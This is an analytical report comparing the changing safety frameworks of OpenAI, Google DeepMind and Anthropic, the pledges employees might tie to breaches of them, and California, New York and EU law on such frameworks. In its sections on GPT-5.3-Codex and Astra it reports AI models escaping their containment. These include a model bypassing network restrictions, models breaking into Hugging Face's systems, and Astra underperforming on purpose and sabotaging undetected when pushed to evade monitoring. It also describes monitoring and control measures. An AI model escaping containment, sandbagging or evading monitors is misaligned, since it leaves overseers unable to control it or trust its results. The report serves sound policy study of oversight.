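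OpenAI addressed the subject again on November 18 in a post on managing risk from training to deployment. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that OpenAI would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and had accepted that its safety-case process would slow releases. OpenAI also disclosed in the post that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed its network restrictions on September 20. A new "control room" can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

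These measures suggest OpenAI's practice has become stricter since August. But employees who pledged to act only on breaches of the Preparedness Framework might have no grounds to stop work if the company later abandoned the measures. To cover the measures, a pledge would have to name the posts as well or describe the measures in its own text.

### Signing a pledge during the rewrite

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework by December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated a specialised hacking model Critical under its safety framework on November 5, so it was still using the existing levels then. Announcing a rewrite doesn't cancel the current text, so employees could still hold the company to version 2.

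However, they might find it harder to persuade colleagues. Managers could say that version 2 is out of date, and OpenAI has already said that it needs to go further. Signatories could answer that the company promised to build on the existing safeguards, so it has no reason to fall below them in the meantime. They could also face a dispute about how binding the framework was meant to be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as "a guide" for identifying progress and planning a response. Version 2 is firmer, saying that OpenAI "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards.

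Tying the pledge to whichever version of the framework is current would be risky during the rewrite, because signatories would be agreeing to enforce a document they hadn't read. The new version might turn the August monitoring rules into firm commitments, or give the company more freedom to relax its safeguards in response to rivals. The pledge could reduce this risk by continuing to use version 2 until signatories had read its replacement and voted on whether to adopt it. Otherwise, the CEO could change what signatories had promised by approving the new text.

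## How Google DeepMind's framework has changed, and what the three revisions share

Google DeepMind came closest to promising a pause in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It softened that wording in February 2025 and dropped it that September. It also added new thresholds, began to cover its own use of models and later raised its security standard, so the framework has not become laxer in every respect. But the text now mostly describes judgments Google will make, so an employee would find it hard to show that the company had broken it.

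### From a warning to a release

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, has five. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with high-impact cyber attacks; and manipulation that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

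Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to flag models that may reach the level before their next assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model has reached the level, Google also writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name, must give approval before the company releases the model to outsiders. For the two research levels, Google needs the same approval before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

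In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It now promises a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It also promises one before releasing a later version if it thinks that version's new or improved abilities could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. The lab may still test a model during training, but signatories can no longer check that testing against a timetable.

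### Four versions

| Version | Main changes to thresholds | If safeguards aren't ready | Role of other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Seven levels covering autonomy, biology, cyber attacks and AI research | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Drops autonomy; adds other weapons of mass destruction and deceptive models | The response plan "may involve" a hold | Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones |
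| 3.0 (September 2025) | Drops automated cyber attacks; adds manipulation | No mention of a hold | Google weighs rivals' models when it judges risk and security |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Adds two lower "tracked" levels; drops the higher of two levels for deceptive models | No mention of a hold | As in 3.0 |

Even the first version let Google adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, instead of stopping work. But it also required Google to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and employees could have tied a pledge to that requirement.

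Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level, which concerned a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The lab explained that its new section on deceptive models covered most of the advanced risk. Anthropic had turned its self-copying threshold into a checkpoint four months earlier, and OpenAI removed its threshold two months later. The labs gave different reasons, but employees whose main fear was self-copying would have lost a trigger for their pledges at all three labs within about six months.

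OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk in April 2025, but Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation five months later. Google calls this addition exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

Google has revised its threshold for accelerating AI research more than any other. In 2024, a model reached it if it "could" significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 referred to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) removed the number, replaced the fixed years with "historical rates" and counted only a model that "has been used" in this way. A model that could double the pace of progress, but that Google had not yet used to do so, would have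 met the threshold in version 2.0 (February) but not in version 3.0 (September). Colleagues would have found the older wording of this threshold easier to apply, although Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0.

The threshold for fully automated research has become easier to reach in one respect. The first version required a model to do the work at a fraction of the cost of human labour, whereas roughly equal cost is now enough. How much work the model must be able to do is less clear, because Google used to refer to the whole research pipeline and now refers to "any team", which could mean a single team or every team. If one team is enough, the threshold gives a much earlier warning than before.

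### Security levels as recommendations

The first framework described five levels of security, from standard industry practice to special hardware that keeps model weights out of almost everyone's reach, but did not match them to thresholds. Since version 2.0, Google has assigned security levels to thresholds using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends Level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI research and Level 4 for one that could automate it. In April 2026, Google raised its recommendation for the three misuse thresholds from Level 2 to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

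These are recommendations for the whole field, and Google writes that they will be of "limited social utility" unless every frontier developer follows them. Since version 3.0, Google has also made security one of its conditions for further developing a model that has reached a critical level. The model meets the condition if it has the recommended security or if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches the security other developers give similar models.

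Suppose Google and two rivals each have a model that has accelerated AI research, and all three protect their models at Level 2. Google recommends Level 3, but because its security matches its rivals', it may judge Level 2 adequate and carry on. If the rivals reason the same way, none of the three ever has to reach Level 3.

Google also made it easier to justify weaker security by pointing to other models. Version 2.0 gave the example of a model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", which is some evidence that the capability isn't very dangerous. In version 3.0 the available models only need to have weaker security, so Google can cite a rival's weaker security as a reason even if the rival's model has done harm.

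### Whether anyone could breach it

The simplest pledge would require staff to stop work if Google trained a model past a critical level without the stated safeguards. This pledge would probably never take effect. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external release, "not internal deployment or further development". Further development has a security condition, but Google can meet it by judging its own security adequate. Google would breach that condition only if it continued without either the recommended security or a judgment that its existing security was adequate, a mistake a competent company would avoid by recording the judgment.

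A few promises are firmer. Google would clearly break its framework if it gave the public a new frontier model without assessing it against the critical levels, or if a model had reached one of those levels and Google released it without a safety case and internal approval. Google also promises to review the framework at least once a year. An employee could pledge to act if Google broke any of these promises, but most staff would have trouble finding out whether a release had been approved. Google doesn't say who gives approval, and the framework has no counterpart to the reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI.

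*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI member writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar complaint. It calls the new version a meaningful improvement but finds the governance section thin, because the section doesn't state who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Version 2.0 at least named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, but later versions don't name them.

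Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30, 2026, shows that the company's safety assessments might provide little that would trigger a pledge. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding the model from the public for the time being. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's own safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google treats a small release as a reason to consider the risk lower, so restricting access was consistent with its framework. That was cautious, but Google had already trained the model, and a pledge about training would have applied only after a finding that the model had reached a threshold and that security was inadequate.

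### METR's escape clause

METR, which helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, expected from the start that a cautious lab might not want to stop while others continued. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) therefore suggested an exception that would let a lab continue in some scenarios if it believed the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included.

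A lab using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to say clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and accept responsibility for going ahead.

None of the present competitor clauses requires such an admission. OpenAI comes closest, since it must publicly acknowledge when it relaxes safeguards because of a rival. But it may relax them only after judging that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, so the announcement would be a reassurance instead of the warning METR wanted. Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Google weighs rivals' models in an internal assessment and doesn't promise to tell anyone when they affect the result. If a model has reached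 a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google "aims" to share information with governments, but it makes no similar commitment to its employees.

The OpenAI and Google clauses also measure a different risk than METR's proposal does. Suppose existing models create a 10% chance of catastrophe and a new one would raise it to 11%. A lab that considers only the risk its own model adds might find one percentage point acceptable. Under METR's proposal, the lab would have to tell its staff that the total risk was unacceptable and that the lab was contributing to it. Both statements could be true, but an employee deciding whether to keep working would probably want to hear the second.

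Such an admission would make an unusually clear trigger, because the company would have made it directly to the people who signed the pledge. But a lab that expected a walk-out would have a strong reason never to make the admission, just as it would avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Signatories could instead promise to act if the lab relaxed a safeguard because of a rival and did not tell them. That would reward openness, though they would still need a way to discover changes the lab did not disclose.

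### The three labs compared

The table uses Anthropic's RSP of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and version 3.1 of Google's framework. Version 3.1 was still the newest Google edition listed on September 23, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may amend | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
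| Notice given | Publication by the day a change takes effect | Announced a rewrite in August 2026 without a date | None promised |
| Competitor clause | Promises to delay depend on rivals' progress and safeguards | May relax safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, but must acknowledge it publicly | May weigh rivals' models and security, with no duty to announce it |
| Who finds that a model has crossed a threshold | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group judges; the CEO or a delegate has the final say | Not named |
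| Whether any clause still requires stopping | Yes, in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Release must wait for internal approval; no explicit duty to stop development |

METR also asked in 2023 that labs not change their policies in a "rushed or opaque way". Google did better in April 2026, when it included a list of changes. Version 3.0 had listed only the earlier editions, so readers had to compare the texts to discover that the sentence about a hold was gone. But the 2026 list doesn't mention that Google removed its second level for deceptive models, a change that might matter to signatories. At that level, monitoring a model's visible reasoning could no longer rule out that the model might undermine human control.

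### What the revisions have in common

All three labs have made their commitments depend more on what rivals do. Google added its condition about other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause ten weeks later. In 2026 Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025. A lab that wants an excuse to relax its commitments can therefore choose among many rivals, and employees who signed a pledge would have to judge whether the comparison was fair.

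The labs have also replaced fixed tests with overall judgments. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, OpenAI gave up its separate score for a model with safeguards, and Google removed the numbers from its research threshold. This may improve their assessments, but employees will find it harder to agree that a lab has crossed a threshold.

Many of the stricter changes concern procedure. Anthropic added Risk Reports and let the Trust demand outside reviews, and OpenAI added a reporting channel. Google's tracked levels make it assess two dangers before they become severe. The level for models able to evade basic oversight replaced a section that Google had called "illustrative only", and it now affects whether Google may release a model. Some substantive requirements also became stricter, including OpenAI's list of security measures and Google's Level 2+. So labs have strengthened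 their frameworks in some ways, as well as weakening them in others. Anthropic and Google have become more willing to examine a danger early, but they promise less about stopping because of it.

The strongest promises to stop date from when the labs thought the dangers were further away. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the original RSP. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its first framework by noting that the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". One explanation is that a promise is easy to make before anyone has to keep it. Another, which Karnofsky favours, is that the labs learned their early promises were badly designed. The texts fit both explanations. Either way, employees should expect a lab to reconsider a promise to stop as the time to keep it approaches.

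The main exception is OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. OpenAI retained this commitment in its 2025 revision, and Astra has since used it.

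## Whether such a trigger would have been met: two OpenAI models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced its duty to halt development at the Critical level with GPT-6 Astra. Earlier that year, there was a dispute over the safeguards due at the lower level, High, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was the current text throughout, so both episodes can show how a current-text trigger might have worked. No employee is known to have signed such a pledge, so the signatories here are hypothetical.

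Suppose OpenAI employees had pledged to stop work if the company trained or used a model past a threshold in its framework without the safeguards listed there. The words "or used" matter because the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex are due when staff use a model on a large scale inside the company, not during training.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI tests for this with hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and simulated break-ins to a computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated break-ins, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

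OpenAI considers a pass on all three tests necessary for High, but not sufficient. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. Sam Altman was less careful, and posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

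If the pledge had required a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, signatories could have argued about which statement counted. A pledge covering any model that OpenAI treats as High would have avoided that argument. OpenAI also wrote that it was activating the safeguards for that level, so the main question was which safeguards those were.

### A sentence about autonomy

The framework's table of thresholds lists four requirements OpenAI must meet for a model with High cyber capability: security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and contributions to better cyber defence. The list attaches no condition to the misalignment safeguards.

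According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, a model that had a "Long-range Autonomy capability" and could also get past OpenAI's technical restrictions might undermine the company's control over every other risk. Long-range Autonomy is OpenAI's name for the Research Category about long attacks without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the system card, OpenAI had said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it did not believe the model had. It conceded that the framework's wording was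 "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading fits the layout of the table, where the safeguards in one column address the risks in the other. The only listed risk from a misaligned model depends on autonomy, so if a model can't act alone for long, the safeguard has little to protect against.

But the condition appears in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as an example of a claim OpenAI might make to show that it has a misaligned model under control. This suggests that the company should argue the point in a safeguards report, for its Safety Advisory Group to review, rather than treat it as a reason not to write one.

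OpenAI lists a safeguards report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, but that doesn't settle the matter. The wording covers any model that is High in a tracked area and mentions no test of autonomy. However, OpenAI could say that listing the report in the row for autonomy implies such a test.

On the text alone, the critics have the stronger case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. But none of them could know what the drafters had intended, and a signatory could reasonably have trusted OpenAI's account of that.

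### Whether the safeguards were missing

OpenAI came close to admitting that it didn't have the disputed safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could detect a harmful action but not prevent it. The company wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, though it thought the monitoring showed that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Signatories could have quoted the system card to argue that a safeguard was missing, without needing any secret documents.

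Those who accepted OpenAI's reading would instead have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. The model's system card contains evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI's own simulated break-ins suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. On other tasks it sometimes stopped early, often because it asked for hints or gave up against instructions.

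So even if two employees agreed on every fact about the model and its safeguards, one who read the requirement as unconditional would have had to stop work in February, while one who accepted OpenAI's explanation would have kept working.

The pledge would also have needed a rule on whether the "current text" includes the company's interpretations of it. OpenAI published its explanation the day it released the model and left the framework unchanged. If signatories had agreed to follow such explanations, OpenAI could have kept the pledge from taking effect with a note in a system card. Otherwise, they would have needed someone else to interpret the text, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle disputes over interpretation before a model ships.

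### The same clause in July

The argument came up again after OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

If Johnston was right about autonomy, the framework required the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. But signatories would have had to decide whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It later said the safeguards it used in production would have prevented the incident. An employee could conclude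 that OpenAI had the protections the framework required, because the framework didn't mention the setting where they were missing.

### Five dates in the release of Astra

If a model has Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. A finding that Astra was Critical would therefore have required a halt unless OpenAI had specified them since publishing version 2.

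| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and described what safeguards at that level must achieve |
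| September 3 | Began releasing Astra |

The last two dates leave very little time. If signatories had waited for the official designation, a pledge that required them to report a breach and give the company a few weeks to respond could not have affected the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on September 1, OpenAI would say only that the widely available version was coming soon.

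### When Astra crossed the threshold

By September, OpenAI had strong evidence for its finding. Astra had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

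It is less clear whether Astra counted as Critical before September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described the August assessment as preliminary and reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. But OpenAI had been equally unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex in February and had treated it as High anyway. A signatory could fairly have asked why the same doubt wasn't enough to treat Astra as Critical.

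OpenAI would probably answer that adding safeguards to a product is much less burdensome than halting development, so it needed stronger evidence to halt. That is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but it also exposes findings to the pressure Karnofsky warned about.

The framework supports a middle course. It requires additional safeguards during development both for models that have reached Critical and for those that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI added such safeguards on August 7. The instruction to halt appears beside the threshold and doesn't mention forecasts.

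Some outsiders believed that OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold before it announced anything about Astra. After the July incident, Calvin told Nolan that an unreleased model involved in it appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and Johnston thought a plain reading supported this. Johnston also thought the point could be disputed, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in July might not have been serious enough.

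But that phrase applies to only one of the two ways to reach Critical. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Signatories would then have had to decide how new the attack was and how well defended the target was. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked whether the models were Critical. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had not taken part in the incident.

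### What standard OpenAI specified

OpenAI's August 7 announcement already listed several controls: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption and other protection for model weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On August 18, OpenAI added that it was separating risky work from the internet so that breaking into one system would not be enough to get out. It was still putting these requirements into effect. Some Astra training and testing already met them, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

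OpenAI's September 1 post, *Path to Astra*, contains the closest thing to a published Critical standard. Under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking well-defended targets. They must also rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes on its own, both inside the company and after release.

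These describe a result, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure success. For example, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't state what percentage would have been too low. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also the test for High, so the post did little to answer the complaint about that wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

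OpenAI has since become more specific, writing in its November 18 post that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. An engineer could check whether a model had live internet access during training much more easily than whether a safeguard is robust.

### Two readings of the halt

On one reading, OpenAI met the condition for a walk-out. OpenAI suspected on August 7 that Astra had Critical capability and later confirmed it, so Astra probably had that capability by then. The framework required the company to halt all further development, including the parts that had strong controls. Yet some training of Astra continued in August, and on August 28 OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of the model, four days before it published its description of Critical safeguards.

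On the other reading, it did not. The duty to halt begins with a finding, which OpenAI published on September 1. Before then, it had announced strict controls and paused the work that didn't meet them. According to OpenAI, the large run restarted only "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". The halt clause requires the company to specify a standard, but not to publish it or add it to the framework. By the time Astra was officially Critical, OpenAI could say that it had a standard and no longer needed to halt.

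The length of any breach depends on which dates a signatory accepts:

| | Standard specified by August 7 | Standard specified by August 28 | Standard specified on September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed on August 7 | No breach | Up to 21 days | 25 days |
| Threshold crossed on September 1 | No breach | No breach | No breach |

A stricter signatory might accept only a revised framework as a specification, since OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. For that signatory, the breach would have begun on one of the two dates and still been ongoing in December.

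The reading that favours OpenAI is stronger if the pledge relies on the company's own findings, because no official finding existed until September 1. If signatories judged for themselves when a model had crossed the threshold, they could reasonably have argued for August 7. They would still have had to decide whether that day's list of controls was a standard or only emergency measures.

### A clause that can stop work only once

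The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard. After that, the company can apply the same standard to the next model with Critical cyber capability and keep working. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported. OpenAI said its researchers had used this model to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, but a pledge based only on the instruction to halt would probably no longer have applied.

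Signatories could still have relied on another rule in the framework, which requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risks from a Critical model during development. To apply it, they would have had to judge whether the safeguards worked, and the evidence on Astra was mixed. Astra made no attempt to break into surrounding systems in tests modelled on the July incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of them.

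But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. One employee might see these results as a reason to stop, since rapid detection is part of the standard. Another might reply that Astra was following testers' instructions and that OpenAI doesn't rely on monitoring alone.

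### A slowdown without a walk-out

OpenAI did slow down, and described "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the framework. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July incident to strengthen its systems, but gave no start or end date. It paused other Astra work on August 7, saying that the model might be Critical. Axios reported that OpenAI described the wider changes as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

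Staff who walked out in August would have been acting against a company that had disclosed a danger before it was sure and had stopped some of its most valuable work. That might have led other labs to disclose less. Staff who stayed would have accepted that "halt" could mean continuing under stricter controls, which would make it harder to object if the company later relaxed them. People who cared equally about safety could have made either choice.

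More information about Astra would not have settled the disagreement, because much of it was about what "halt" and "specified" mean. The signatories could have resolved some of this in advance by pledging to treat a model as past the threshold as soon as OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out, and to recognise a safeguard standard only once the company had published it with a list of named controls. Under those terms, the dispute over August 7 would have narrowed to whether that day's list was detailed enough.

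Employees drafting a pledge would have been less likely to foresee the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote the sentence about autonomy, worked with it for almost ten months, and said in February that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If OpenAI can miss an ambiguity in its own framework, employees will miss some in their pledge too. They would need to agree beforehand on who will interpret the text when they disagree, and on whether to accept that interpretation even when they think it is wrong.

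## What the law requires of a published framework

If employees disagree about whether their lab has broken its safety framework, a court may eventually decide. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code with similar duties. But these rules mostly hold a lab to whatever it has written. OpenAI and Anthropic also address their legal duties in documents separate from the frameworks their employees know best.

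### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

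The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, how it reduces the risks it finds and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. The company chooses what to promise on each. The law doesn't set any thresholds or specify which safeguards should apply when a model reaches one.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, publishing changes to its RSP by the day they take effect. Under the legal deadline, a lab could weaken its framework on June 1, release a model on June 5 and publish the new text on July 1. SB 53 doesn't specify which text binds the lab in the meantime, and signatories might keep working for weeks believing the old rule still applied. Their one chance to notice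 would be the report the lab must publish by the day it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is complying with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it might cover managers' assurances to staff. Signatories who suspected a breach could ask for a written answer, and the company would take a legal risk if it lied.

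Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Losing a few dozen senior researchers for three months would probably cost a leading lab far more.

### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 forbids labs to retaliate against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries from a model that has escaped control. The protection applies to an employee who reports a concern with reasonable cause to believe that the lab is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated the law, for example by breaking its own framework. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must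 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large labs must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation and any action taken. Anthropic's RSP contains no such promise. A pledge that requires signatories to report a breach before walking out could base its deadline on the monthly updates, for instance by giving the lab until the second update to show that it has fixed the problem.

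The protection is narrower than a pledge would need. Many engineers who train models aren't covered employees because they don't have a safety role. Covered employees may disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Fellow signatories aren't on that list, so an evaluator who showed them confidential test results to help them decide whether to walk out would have no protection under this part of the law.

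These provisions protect employees for reporting but not for refusing to work. However, SB 53 leaves in place an older and broader California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which also protects employees who refuse to take part in activity that would violate a statute. A lab that breaks its statutory framework violates SB 53, so an employee who stopped work for that reason might have a legal defence. The defence would be harder to make if the lab had broken only a voluntary policy, or if the employee had refused all work instead of just the work that broke the rule. No court is known to have ruled on such a case.

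### New York and the European Union

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duties to publish a framework, comply with it and explain material changes within 30 days. It requires more than California's law by making a company describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and it provides for further rules. Labs will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

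New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A lab that broke its framework three times could owe up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. Employees can't sue under the act, and none of its ten sections is about protecting those who report.

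A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agrees to proceed with a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks, meaning its potential for large-scale harm, are acceptable. Neither state law has such a rule. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

The Code leaves the company to judge what risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company makes this judgment by reviewing the model's capabilities, adding a safety margin and considering how well its safeguards work. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough protection. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might later undermine that conclusion. An employee could check whether this record exists, although OpenAI doesn't promise to publish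 it.

### Two documents at the same lab

OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. For the EU, the same document is only a public summary of a fuller framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic similarly writes in the RSP that it handles its statutory duties in separate documents. An employee who assumes that California law enforces the RSP or the Preparedness Framework may therefore be mistaken.

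OpenAI's statutory document covers more dangers than its voluntary one. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes harmful manipulation, which has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and has a separate category for loss of control. A model reaches the second of that category's three tiers if it performs about as well as a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its written reasoning. The document also has no competitor clause.

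But OpenAI promises less about what it will do when it finds one of these dangers. It doesn't list the safeguards for each tier, and says only that it will use "appropriate" ones. It hasn't defined any tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around oversight, so an employee worried about what happens during training would find little to rely on.

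The statutory document is harder to change quietly than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must present material updates to the statutory document to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The CEO can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 requires a published explanation only for changes to the statutory document. OpenAI does not promise in either document to give notice before a change takes effect.

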